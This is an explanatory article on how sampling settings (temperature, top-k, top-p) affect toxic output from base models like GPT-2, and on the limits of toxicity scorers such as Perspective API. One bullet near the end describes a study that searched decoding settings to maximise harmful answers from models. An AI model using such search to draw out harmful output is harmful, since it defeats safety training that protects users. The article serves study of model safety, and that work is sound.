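# Why toxic words sit in the tail of a language model's predictions, and how sampling from the tail produces toxic text

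## How a language model picks words and how toxicity is scored

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word in a passage is. It writes by picking a word, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Most of the text these models learn from is civil. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an automated detector over the web pages used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, and it rated 4.3% of them as toxic, meaning roughly rude or abusive. Yet such a model sometimes swears even after a polite opening.

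In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) proposed that toxic words are mostly in the tail, the thousands of improbable words that share a small part of the model's probability at each step. A model that picks its words by random sampling will sometimes pick one from the tail. According to the paper, GPT-2 does this too often because it spreads its probability more evenly than its training text warrants.

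### From scores to a drawn token

The unit a model predicts is the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Common words have a token of their own, and the model assembles rarer ones from several pieces. At each step it computes one number, a score or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, which in GPT-2's case means about 50,000 numbers. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, then

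$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values sum to one, which gives the next-token distribution. Because an exponential is never zero, every token has some chance of being picked, even if it would be absurd in context.

For example, an invented model with only eight tokens is given the prompt "My neighbour is a". The second column below lists its score for each token. The exponentials of these scores are 42, 24, 16, 10, 4, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 100, so each exponential is also the token's probability as a percentage.

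| Token | Score | Full sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 3.74 | 42% | 64.9% | 27.1% | 51.2% | 45.7% |
| nurse | 3.18 | 24% | 21.2% | 20.4% | 29.3% | 26.1% |
| student | 2.77 | 16% | 9.4% | 16.7% | 19.5% | 17.4% |
| lawyer | 2.30 | 10% | 3.7% | 13.2% | 0 | 10.9% |
| poet | 1.39 | 4% | 0.6% | 8.3% | 0 | 0 |
| moron | 0.69 | 2% | 0.15% | 5.9% | 0 | 0 |
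| spoon | 0 | 1% | 0.04% | 4.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1% | 0.04% | 4.2% | 0 | 0 |

Full sampling draws the next token from the whole, unmodified distribution, so this model produces an insult about the neighbour once in fifty tries on average. The model then adds the token to the prompt, computes new scores, and repeats the process until the text ends.

Some decoding methods involve no randomness. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. Beam search extends several partial continuations at once and keeps those with the highest total probability.

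### Temperature and cut-offs

Temperature is a number $T$ that divides every score before the softmax:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T = 0.5$ the gaps between scores double, and "moron" drops from 2% of draws to about 0.15%. Lowering the temperature shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, but every token can still be drawn. At $T = 2$ the gaps halve, and "moron" rises to almost 6% of draws.

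Truncation does remove them. It picks a set $S$ of tokens to keep, sets all others to zero and rescales the survivors so that they again sum to one:

$$P'(i) = \frac{P(i)}{\sum_{j \in S} P(j)} \ \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad P'(i) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

In top-k sampling, $S$ is the set of the $k$ most probable tokens. With $k = 3$, these tokens hold 82% of the probability, and dividing each token's probability by 0.82 gives the sixth column. With $k = 6$, "moron" would be in $S$ with a probability of 2.04%, slightly more than under full sampling, because the probability of the two excluded tokens is redistributed among the six that remain.

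Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, fixes the probability to keep and lets the number of tokens vary. $S$, called the nucleus, is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The running total down the table is 42%, 66%, 82%, 92%, so at $p = 0.9$ the nucleus holds four tokens. The other four are the tail, and their combined probability of 8% is the tail mass. The border between head and tail depends on $p$, so at $p = 0.95$ "poet" would move into the head.

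Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced top-p because no single $k$ suits every context. After some prompts, hundreds of nouns would fit, and a small $k$ excludes most of them. After others, only one or two words make sense, and a large $k$ admits words that don't. They report that the nucleus typically holds between one and a thousand tokens. The tens of thousands of tokens outside it each have a tiny probability, but together they are likely enough to be sampled that they can make a text incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues blamed this "unreliable tail" for the incoherence of GPT-2's output under full sampling. They were concerned with the quality of the text rather than with abusive language. A cut-off depends only on probability, so in the table it discards "poet" along with "moron".

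### What a toxicity score measures

Studies that generate hundreds of thousands of passages produce too many for people to read, so researchers use a classifier to score them. Gehman and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used the Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help publishers moderate comments. It gives each text a score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* calls a comment toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that people would probably quit the conversation. The service also scores insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit language separately.

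Jigsaw's toxicity scores are based on human ratings. According to a copy of Jigsaw's documentation hosted by ModsysML, three to ten paid raters tag each training comment as toxic or not, and the label is the share who tagged it as toxic. If six out of ten do, the label is 0.6. The classifier then learns to predict that share from the text. Jigsaw, as quoted in a GitHub discussion, gives the example that "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 because eight in ten people would find it toxic. The version that Gehman and colleagues used was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later model trained on 38 million labelled comments, most of them in English. This model reads raw characters, which helps it with misspelt and disguised insults.

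Whether a score really is a probability is a matter of dispute. Gehman and colleagues treat it as one, on the ground that Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call the scores uncalibrated and point out that Jigsaw normalised them on a set that was half toxic and half civil, a mix that no real body of text resembles. The two positions are closer than they look. Suppose a score of 0.9 does mean a 90% chance of toxicity in a half-and-half mix. In a collection where only one text in twenty is toxic, Bayes' rule cuts that to

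$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

So an absolute figure such as "4.3% of documents are toxic" is less reliable than a comparison between two sets of text scored by the same version of the tool.

### Average, share and maximum

Studies summarize thousands of toxicity scores in a single number, using measures that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model continues one prompt 25 times, and 24 of the continuations score 0.10 while one scores 0.80. The average score is 0.128. The share of continuations scoring at least 0.5, the usual threshold for calling a text toxic, is 4%. The maximum is 0.80, and the average of such maxima over many prompts is the *expected maximum toxicity*.

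Xu and colleagues report average toxicity, which can rise because a few texts become much more toxic or because many become slightly more toxic. You can't tell which from the average alone. Gehman and colleagues use expected maximum toxicity, which measures the worst case and depends heavily on how many texts the model generates. For GPT-2 writing without a prompt, it was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100.

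Gehman and colleagues also report the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) lists this "toxicity probability" separately from the share of texts that are toxic, and the two can differ widely. For GPT-2 on civil prompts, sampled with top-p at 0.9, the toxicity probability was 48%. If every continuation had the same chance $q$ of being toxic, then $1 - (1-q)^{25} = 0.48$, and $q$ would be about 2.6%. Real prompts differ in how risky they are, so the true average is higher than 2.6%, but it could still be a small fraction of 48%.

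The civil prompts in that test were also unusual. Gehman and colleagues chose sentences from the web so that half scored as toxic, then split each into a prompt and a continuation. Only 21,744 of the roughly 99,000 prompts were themselves toxic, so about a third of the civil prompts must be the first halves of toxic sentences. A model that continues those with toxic text may simply be predicting accurately.

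### Where the scores go wrong

Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors like Perspective rely too much on swear words and slurs, so they miss subtler hostility and flag harmless text. This matters for the tail argument, which is about single words. One improbable swear word raises the score a great deal, while a sneer made of ordinary, probable words may not raise it at all. Toxicity measured this way will therefore seem to depend more on individual words than it would to a human reader.

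Harmless statements that name a minority, such as "I am a gay man", also score too high. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that users ran into such errors even though the model had done well on its test data. According to Jigsaw's documentation, the false alarms occur because words like "black", "muslim" and "gay" appear disproportionately in abusive training comments. Text in African American English scores too high as well. Hartmann and colleagues note that outsiders cannot establish why, because Jigsaw did not document who the raters were or what instructions they had.

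*RealToxicityPrompts* compared Perspective's scores with ratings by its first three authors on 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. The ratings agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 outputs, and the correlation between ratings and scores was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 outputs. With samples this small, the eight-point gap in agreement could be chance, though the drop in correlation is harder to dismiss. Perspective seems to be less accurate on GPT-2's text, so claims that a model's output is more toxic than its training text call for some caution.

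The toxicity scorer also changed without notice. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored Gehman and colleagues' prompts in February 2023, the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Some of the changes corrected clear errors, such as the score for a sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, which dropped from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable, even for identical text.

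Soon nobody will be able to repeat the measurements at all. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with moving elsewhere; Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests after February. No single successor has taken over. Hartmann and colleagues review the candidates:

- Detoxify, the most used open classifier, learned from Jigsaw's own public datasets and so inherits its notion of toxicity.
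- OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind it can change silently, just as Perspective's did.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which anyone can download, apply whatever written policy the user supplies, so two studies may be measuring different things.

They have also published Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to check old results, but not to score new text.

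### Base models and safety-trained models

GPT-2 is a base model, which means it was trained only to predict the next token in existing text. The chat assistants that most people now use start the same way, but are then trained further on examples of good answers and on human judgements of which of two replies is better. Among other things, this training steers them away from abuse. These safety-trained models still compute scores, apply a softmax and draw tokens, and temperature and cut-offs work as described above, but the extra training changes the scores.

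Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared base models with versions that their developers had tuned to follow instructions. On civil prompts, the "toxicity probability" of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 20.3% to 2.6% with tuning, and that of Mistral 7B fell from 21.7% to 4.7%. Zhang and colleagues describe this figure as an average score, so it can't be compared with GPT-2's 48%, which is the chance of at least one toxic text in 25. But each tuned model can still be compared with its base version, and the drop means that a finding about GPT-2's tail may not apply to a chat assistant.

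## The argument and the experiment behind it

The claim about the tail concerns base models, and Xu and colleagues tested two of them, GPT-2 Large and CTRL. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. CTRL, which Salesforce released in 2019, has 1.6 billion. The researchers had both models write thousands of stories under different decoding settings and scored the stories for toxicity. They used the changes in scores between settings to infer where toxic words were in the distribution.

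### The story-prompt experiment

Xu and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas from a Reddit forum, to represent ordinary creative writing. Two examples are "You are a god that hunts other gods" and "Write a happy story about a dog". Each model continued every prompt for up to 200 tokens. The researchers used the Perspective API to score only the continuations, so the wording of a prompt did not count towards the score. The result for each setting is the average of 5,000 scores.

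The researchers varied the temperature, the k of top-k, the p of top-p and the number of partial continuations that beam search keeps. They kept the temperature at 1 when they varied any of the other three. They repeated the sweep on toxic prompts, and later reused the 130,000 texts that GPT-2 wrote in that second sweep, 5,000 for each of 26 settings. No human annotators checked the scores, because the researchers did not want to expose them to highly toxic text.

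On the story prompts, raising p did not change GPT-2's toxicity until p reached 0.9, while CTRL's toxicity began to rise at 0.8. Lowering the temperature reduced toxicity, and raising k increased it.

Toxicity did not rise between k = 10 and k = 40, however. Later in the paper, Xu and colleagues list GPT-2's average toxicity on the story prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, as 21.56 at k = 10, 20.60 at k = 20 and 20.89 at k = 40. Whatever increase they saw must therefore have come at larger values of k. This fits the top-p result, where the cut-off could also be loosened a good deal before toxicity went up.

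Xu and colleagues concluded that toxic tokens are "more likely to reside in the tail".

### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Toxic tokens are over-represented in the tail.
2. Full sampling draws from the tail, and truncation does not.
3. The model's distribution is flatter than its training corpus, so the tail gets more probability than it should.
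4. Therefore full sampling produces more toxicity than the corpus contains.

The first premise is an inference from the sweep, because Xu and colleagues did not report how much probability GPT-2 gave to particular swear words and slurs, or how those words ranked among the alternatives. The second premise is true by definition. Xu and colleagues measured something close to the third by comparing how often tokens appear in the corpus with the average probability GPT-2 gave them.

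Xu and colleagues found that a sample of GPT-2's training text had an average toxicity of 0.133, well below that of the model's stories. They did not test their explanation that the tail was responsible for the difference.

The first and third premises also depend on each other. Suppose toxic tokens made up one thousandth of the head's probability and the same fraction of the tail's. A flatter distribution would shift probability from head to tail, but the chance of drawing a toxic token would stay at one in a thousand. Flattening therefore raises toxicity only if the tail is more toxic than the head. Similarly, a toxic tail would not make a model more toxic than its corpus if the model gave the tail the same probability it has in the corpus.

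### Ten percent of what?

Xu and colleagues mistakenly describe the toxic part of the distribution as "the last 10%" of tokens for GPT-2 and the last 20% for CTRL. The p in top-p is an amount of probability, so the tokens beyond p = 0.9 make up the last 10% of the probability, which is a very different set from the last 10% of tokens.

GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Holtzman and colleagues reported that the nucleus typically holds a thousand at most, so the tail usually contains at least 98% of the vocabulary. Most of those tokens are harmless. A typical one is "spoon" in "My neighbour is a spoon".

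The first premise requires only that toxic tokens take up a larger share of the tail's probability than of the head's, so they can still be rare in the tail.

### What a sweep over p can show

A little algebra shows how the toxicity curve relates to the position of toxic tokens. Take a single step of generation and rank the tokens from most to least probable. Let $T(p)$ be the total probability of the toxic tokens inside the nucleus, before rescaling. The nucleus as a whole has a probability of about $p$ (slightly more in practice, because the last token to enter usually overshoots). After rescaling, the chance of drawing a toxic token is therefore

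$$r(p) = \frac{T(p)}{p}$$

At $p = 1$ nothing is cut, and $r(1)$ is the toxic rate under full sampling.

At any one step this curve is jagged. In the eight-token example, it is zero until the nucleus is large enough to include "moron", jumps to 2.04%, and then falls to 2% as the last two tokens enter. A sweep produces a smooth curve because it averages over up to a million steps for 5,000 stories of 200 tokens.

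Now suppose the curve is flat up to 0.9, at some level $c$. Then $T(p) = cp$, so toxic tokens have the same share of the probability at every depth of the head. For example, the most probable tenth contains as much toxicity as the tenth between 0.8 and 0.9. Since $c$ need not be zero, a flat curve could mean either that the head has no toxic tokens or that they are spread evenly through it.

If the curve rises after 0.9, the tail must have a higher toxic share than the head. Call the tail's share $t$. Full sampling draws from the head nine times in ten and from the tail once in ten, so

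$$r(1) = 0.9c + 0.1t, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad t = c + 10\,\bigl(r(1) - c\bigr)$$

The following figures are invented, but they have the shape that Xu and colleagues describe:

| p | Toxic probability in the nucleus, T(p) | Chance of drawing a toxic token, T(p)/p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03% | 0.10% |
| 0.6 | 0.06% | 0.10% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.15% |

Here the tail, which is the last tenth of the probability, contains 0.06 percentage points of toxic tokens, so its toxic share is 0.6%, six times that of the head. The concentration ratio, which compares the tail with the whole distribution, is 0.6 divided by 0.15, or 4. Although toxic tokens are over-represented in the tail, the head contains 0.09 of the 0.15 points, so 60% of the toxic tokens that full sampling produces would come from the head.

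"Over-represented in the tail" is thus a weaker claim than "mostly in the tail". For the tail to supply more than half of the toxic tokens, $0.1t$ would have to exceed $0.9c$, so full sampling would have to produce over 1.8 times as many toxic tokens as sampling at p = 0.9. A smaller rise would still support the first premise, but the head would remain the main source of toxic tokens.

Because the tail has only a tenth of the probability, any error in $r(1) - c$ becomes ten times larger in $t$. If the true rate under full sampling were 0.14% instead of 0.15%, $t$ would drop from 0.6% to 0.5%.

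Xu and colleagues plotted average toxicity scores rather than rates of toxic tokens. Perspective gives even harmless text a score above zero, which may hide small changes in the number of toxic words. The sweep can therefore show whether the head or the tail is more toxic, but you can't calculate the tail's toxic share by putting these scores into the formula.

The temperature result agrees with the first premise but doesn't show that toxic tokens lie beyond a particular cutoff, such as 0.9. Lowering the temperature moves probability towards more likely tokens throughout the distribution, so a drop in toxicity shows only that toxic tokens tend to be less likely than the ones that replace them.

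### Earlier tokens change later ones

The algebra describes one step with the preceding text held fixed. In a real sweep the preceding text changes too, because each token the model draws affects every later distribution.

A model writing a story about a picnic might draw the word "gangster" from the tail. The word isn't toxic, but once the gangster starts talking, swear words become much more likely, and some may enter the head. A cut-off at 0.9 would have prevented the swearing by excluding "gangster". The sweep would therefore show toxicity only at cut-offs above 0.9, even though the swear words themselves came from the head. Truncation would still reduce toxicity, but the first premise would not correctly explain why.

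This could happen often. If the tail holds 10% of the probability, a fully sampled story of 200 tokens contains about 20 tokens from it, and any of them can change the story's direction.

Strict cut-offs may also add toxicity through repetition. Holtzman and colleagues found that decoding methods that aim for the most probable text produce poor and repetitive writing. The repeated text may be harmless, but it may also be an insult. GPT-2's top-k results show a faint sign of this effect. Its stories at k = 10 were the least varied of the three settings, with a diversity score of 54 against 62 at k = 20 and 68 at k = 40, and they were also slightly the most toxic. The simplest explanation for the flat curve is still that toxic tokens are spread evenly through the head, but it could also be flat because repetition adds some toxicity at low settings and rarer words add a similar amount at high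 ones.

The argument has more difficulty explaining the results for beam search. Xu and colleagues advise against beam search for creative writing, partly because its output was relatively toxic. Random draws from the tail can't have caused this, because beam search looks for the most probable continuations. However, their advice draws on both the story prompts and the toxic ones, and the sharp rise in toxicity they saw with beam search came on the toxic prompts.

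A more direct test would take a fixed set of passages, compute the model's distribution at each position, and add up the probability of toxic tokens inside and outside the nucleus. This would give $T(p)$ itself, without sampling or a toxicity classifier.

### Other sweeps of decoding settings

Two other studies from 2022 varied the same kinds of settings, though both were mainly about fairness between groups of people.

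Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, tested the smallest GPT-2 and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo from the research group EleutherAI. Their prompts mentioned a person or a group, as in "The man worked as". They varied p from 0.1 to 0.9, k from 10 to 2,000 and the temperature from 0.4 to 0.9, generated 100 texts per prompt at each setting, and cut each text to a single sentence. They measured sentiment and "regard" rather than toxicity, counting the share of texts with negative sentiment and the share that put the group in a bad light.

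Both shares rose as the settings allowed more varied text. With GPT-Neo, raising p increased the share of texts with negative regard from 14.2% to 34.9% for prompts about Christians, and from 37.6% to 45.5% for prompts about atheists. The gap between the two groups shrank from 23 points to 11 because the share rose more for prompts about Christians.

Looser sampling produced nastier text, but the increase can't have come from the last 10% of the probability, because the sweep stopped at p = 0.9 and the models never sampled from that part. The whole increase took place in the range where Xu and colleagues found GPT-2's toxicity to be flat, so it supports their argument less than it first appears to.

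Dhamala and colleagues also counted generated words that appeared on a list of 4,783 negative words, which is more direct evidence of where such tokens are in the distribution. For prompts about Christians, the share of negative words rose from 0.34% at p = 0.1 to 1.67% at p = 0.9. The reasoning about slices of probability applies here too. If negative words have a 0.34% share of the top of the distribution and a 1.67% share of the whole nucleus at 0.9, their share of the part in between must be above 1.67%, about five times their share of the top. For atheists the share rose only from 2.26% to 2.63%, so negative words were already common among the most likely tokens.

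The two studies don't contradict each other. A list of almost 5,000 negative words must include many that aren't abusive, and these may well become more common at moderate depths while slurs and swear words do not. The models, prompts and text lengths also differed. Still, the contrast suggests there is no general boundary at 0.9 beyond which language turns unpleasant. Where the rise begins depends on the measure and the prompt's topic.

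Some of the ugliest examples came from strict cut-offs. At p = 0.2, a model completed "the woman worked as a" with "prostitute for a year before she was arrested". None of those words is a slur or a swear word, and each was among the most likely choices at its step. A cut-off does not remove stereotypes to which the model assigns high probability.

One objection to the tail argument is that text sampled with a high p is often incoherent, and a classifier might rate it as hostile for that reason. To check this, Dhamala and colleagues, in the same study, took 1,489 well-written sentences and swapped words around at random. The share that the classifier rated negative in regard fell slightly, from 23.9% to 23.7% with a tenth of the words swapped and to 21.7% with half of them swapped. They did not test Perspective, which might behave differently, but the result makes it less likely that garbled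 sentences alone explain a rise in negative scores.

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, measured toxicity as a ratio between groups, for instance by dividing the average toxicity of a model's texts about women by that of its texts about men. GPT-2's ten-token continuations about women were more toxic than those about men at a temperature of 1, but less toxic at 0.6. With beam search, the ratio ranged from 0.82 to 1.65 depending on the length of the text and the number of beams.

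These ratios can't confirm or refute the tail argument, because a higher temperature could double the toxicity of both groups' texts without changing the ratio. Akyürek and colleagues also did not vary p. Their results are more useful as a warning about how far to trust a single sweep. Lengthening GPT-2's continuations from 10 tokens to 50 raised the ratio of women to men from 1.07 to 1.43. The choice of scorer mattered even more. For the same kind of ten-token texts from GPT-3, the ratio was 1.83 with the open classifier Detoxify but 0.85 with Perspective, which reverses the direction of the bias. Xu and colleagues used one scorer and one maximum length throughout, so it's unclear whether their thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 would hold with a different scorer or length.

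### Sweeps on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the story-prompt sweep on a newer base model, so the thresholds rest on two models from 2019. Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly keeps the decoding settings fixed when measuring toxicity, or varies them and measures something else. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) similarly complain that safety tests usually treat temperature as a fixed technical detail.

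*RealToxicityPrompts* is still the usual source of prompts for toxicity studies. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it with the smallest GPT-2, keeping p at 0.9 and temperature at 1 throughout. Zhang and colleagues tested seven newer models, but they studied which models and prompt wordings lead to toxic text rather than how sampling affects it.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) come closest to a comparison in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. They ran the base model Qwen3-4B on prompts selected for being hard to continue politely, and its average maximum toxicity was 0.34 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.59 at a temperature of 1. But the first figure averages the most toxic of three texts per prompt and the second averages the most toxic of 25, so the figures don't show how much of the rise is due to temperature.

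Studies of other harms have produced mixed results:

- In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with stereotypes in Nepali culture, models agreed with biased statements more often at higher temperatures. Their average agreement rose from 0.36 at temperature 0 to 0.43 at temperature 1. The rate at which they completed sentences in a biased way hardly changed with p, staying between 0.740 and 0.751.
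- *DIF* (2025), a test of implicit bias, found that changing the temperature added noise to the scores without a clear pattern across models.
- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 in models after further training. Harmful answers became more common at 0.7 in the models built on Llama but not in those built on Mistral. Even for Llama, the results of five training runs varied so much that a researcher with only one run might have concluded the opposite.
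- *Code Red!* (2025) describes a deliberate search for dangerous settings. Its authors had an optimiser adjust temperature, p, k and a penalty on repetition in ten models, with the aim of getting as many harmful answers to programming requests as possible. The settings made little difference, although ten attempts per model is a short search for four settings at once.

The tail argument is about single draws, and one can be enough to produce an insult. A harmful answer to a programming request takes many consistent choices in a row. A weak effect of temperature or p on harmful instructions is therefore little evidence for or against the argument.

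## Why toxic words tend to be improbable words

The sweeps are indirect evidence that GPT-2's tail is more toxic than its head. Another reason to expect this is that most writing contains very little abuse. How strongly this supports the claim depends on which of two senses of "tail" is meant.

### Rare words and improbable words

A word can be rare in the language as a whole, or improbable at a particular point in a text, given what comes before. Top-k and top-p act only on the probabilities at the current step. But Xu and colleagues used overall frequencies to compare GPT-2 with its training text, so their comparison does not directly show what a cut-off removes.

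How common a word is overall often doesn't match how probable it is in a given context. For example, "of" is one of the most common words in English but has almost no chance of following "My neighbour is a", while "grail" is rare but a likely next word after "Holy".

Swear words can be likely too. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) lists the tokens that GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) ranked highest after several short prompts. After "Holy", the top five were, in order, "shit", "crap", "cow", "hell" and "fuck". "Shit" also came first after "You are such a piece of" and "So I'm starting to think she's full of". Top-k and top-p sampling would not remove it in these cases, however strict the cut-off, because they always keep the most probable token.

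This can happen even when the prompt isn't hostile. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led all five of the unmodified models they tested to write at least one extremely toxic continuation. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". An opening quotation mark means a character is about to speak, and if that character has just slammed a door, a swear word may well be the most likely next word.

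Swear words are also not the rarest items in GPT-2's vocabulary. The LessWrong post *glitch token catalog almost a full clear* lists the tokens that appear least often in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They include control characters and "glitch tokens", which make the model behave erratically. The list also includes "@#&", which appears in only 25 files, in 24 of them to censor a swear word.

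### How often people swear

Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data and 2.1% of those in OpenWebText were toxic, meaning they scored at least 0.5. They called both rates consistent with an earlier estimate that 0.1% to 3% of online content is abusive, although 4.3% is above that range. The 4.3% rate is also odd because OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit forums.

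Even a toxic document consists mostly of ordinary words, so toxic words must be much rarer than toxic documents. Linguists and psychologists have counted them. *The Utility and Ubiquity of Taboo Words* (Jay, 2009) reviews field studies of recorded speech. *Swearing in informal spoken English* (Love, 2021) counts how often 16 swear words occur in two large collections of British conversation. Monash Lens' *201 ways to say ‘f\*ck’* describes a study of 1.7 billion words from news sites, blogs, organisations and governments, excluding social media.

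| Kind of language | Share of words that are swear words | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech, several studies | 0.3% to 0.7% | Jay |
| MySpace pages | 0.2% | Jay |
| British conversation, 1990s | 0.23% | Love |
| British conversation, 2010s | 0.14% | Love |
| American websites | 0.036% | Monash Lens |
| British websites | 0.025% | Monash Lens |
| Australian websites | 0.022% | Monash Lens |

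The counts used different word lists, so small differences between rows mean little. Love also suspects that people swore less in the 2010s recordings because they knew they were being recorded. But the rate in speech is roughly ten times the rate on websites. GPT-2 learned from web pages, so the website figures are the better guide to its training text. On American websites, about one word in 2,800 was vulgar.

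Swearing is only a rough proxy for toxicity. Jay counts "hell" and "oh my god" as swearing, and notes that people often swear out of habit or in praise. Love's list leaves out insults such as "moron".

The most common swear words are not rare by the standards of a model's vocabulary. In Jay's counts, ten words or phrases accounted for about 80% of public swearing, and "fuck" and "shit" alone for between a third and a half. If those two make up a third of the vulgar words on American websites, each would account for about 0.006% of the text on average. GPT-2's average token accounts for one part in 50,000, or 0.002%, and most tokens fall below that average because a few very common words take up so much of any text. These two swear words would therefore be more frequent than most of the vocabulary. By contrast, Jay found that people used the strongest slurs relatively seldom in public throughout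 the twenty years his counts covered.

### Why most contexts make toxic words unlikely

A word's overall frequency is the average of its probabilities at every point in the text. If $f$ is the frequency of a group of words and $P_c$ is their combined probability in context $c$, then

$$f = \text{average of } P_c \text{ over all contexts}$$

Probabilities cannot be negative, so their average can be low only if few of them are high. Markov's inequality limits the share of contexts in which $P_c$ is at least $a$ to at most $f/a$. With $f = 0.036\%$, all vulgar words together can have a probability of 1% or more in at most 3.6% of contexts, and 10% or more in at most 0.36%. This assumes that the model's average probability for these words matches their frequency in the text, but they would still be improbable in most contexts unless the mismatch were very large.

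The inequality also applies to botanical terms and any other uncommon vocabulary. Toxic words also cluster, which makes them even less likely in most places. In one study that Jay describes, some people did not swear at all in a day, while swear words made up 3.4% of another person's speech. Love found that students in the 2010s swore about twice as often as middle-class adults. On the web, at most 13.3% of the Americans in the data used a vulgar word, according to Monash Lens. Gehman and colleagues found the same unevenness in OpenWebText. Unreliable news sites had a larger share of toxic documents than reliable ones, and pages shared on banned or restricted Reddit forums were considerably more toxic than the rest.

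One of their results seems to contradict this. In the sentences they split into prompts and continuations, more toxic prompts tended to have very slightly less toxic continuations (a correlation of −0.08). This is probably because they picked half of the sentences for being toxic, and if a toxic sentence has a civil prompt, the abuse must be in the continuation.

The scores of toxic words seem to rise and fall together inside the model. Lee and colleagues found several components in GPT-2 Medium's weights that promote toxic language. One of them raises the scores of "shit", "crap", "fuck", "garbage" and "trash" together when the context activates it. To test its effect, they subtracted this component from the model's last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to provoke very toxic text. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

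Because the softmax is exponential, a modest increase in a token's score can move it from the tail to the head of the distribution. In the eight-token example, "moron" has a probability of 2% after "My neighbour is a". Adding 3 to its score multiplies its exponential by about 20 and raises its probability to 29%, just behind "teacher" at 30%. An earlier sentence about the neighbour playing loud music at three in the morning might raise the score by that much.

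Clustering therefore strengthens the tail argument in most contexts, where it makes vulgar words less probable, and weakens it in the few contexts where it makes them more probable. If vulgar words had a probability of 0.036% in every context, they would nearly always be in the tail. If they had a probability of 36% in one context out of a thousand and zero elsewhere, their overall frequency would be the same, but they would usually come from the head when they appeared. Real text lies somewhere between these two cases, so we can't tell from low overall frequency alone whether most of the toxic probability lies in the head or the tail.

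### The concentration ratio

The concentration ratio, which came to 4 in the invented sweep over p, has a simple general formula. Let $m$ be the tail mass, $\tau$ the total probability of all toxic tokens, and $s$ the fraction of $\tau$ that lies in the tail. The toxic share of the tail's probability is $s\tau/m$, and the toxic share of the whole distribution is $\tau$. Dividing one by the other gives

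$$R = \frac{s\tau/m}{\tau} = \frac{s}{m}$$

Suppose toxic tokens have a total probability of 0.001 at some step, and half of that is in the last tenth of the distribution. Then $s = 0.5$, $m = 0.1$ and $R = 5$, so toxic tokens are five times as concentrated in the tail as in the distribution overall.

Cutting off the tail removes half of the toxic probability, but it also removes a tenth of all probability, and rescaling the remainder pushes the toxic rate up a little:

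$$\tau' = \frac{(1-s)\,\tau}{1-m} = \frac{0.0005}{0.9} \approx 0.00056$$

A cut-off aimed at the tail, where toxic tokens are concentrated, lowers the toxic rate by only 44%.

The same formula gives the effect of removing the last tenth for other ratios:

| Concentration ratio | Toxic probability in the tail | Toxic rate before | Toxic rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.100% | 0.106% | +6% |
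| 1 | 10% | 0.100% | 0.100% | none |
| 2 | 20% | 0.100% | 0.089% | −11% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.100% | 0.056% | −44% |
| 9 | 90% | 0.100% | 0.011% | −89% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.100% | 0% | −100% |

If the tail holds one tenth of the probability mass, the ratio is at most 10, which it reaches when every toxic token is in the tail. If the ratio is below 1, truncating the tail makes toxic tokens more likely.

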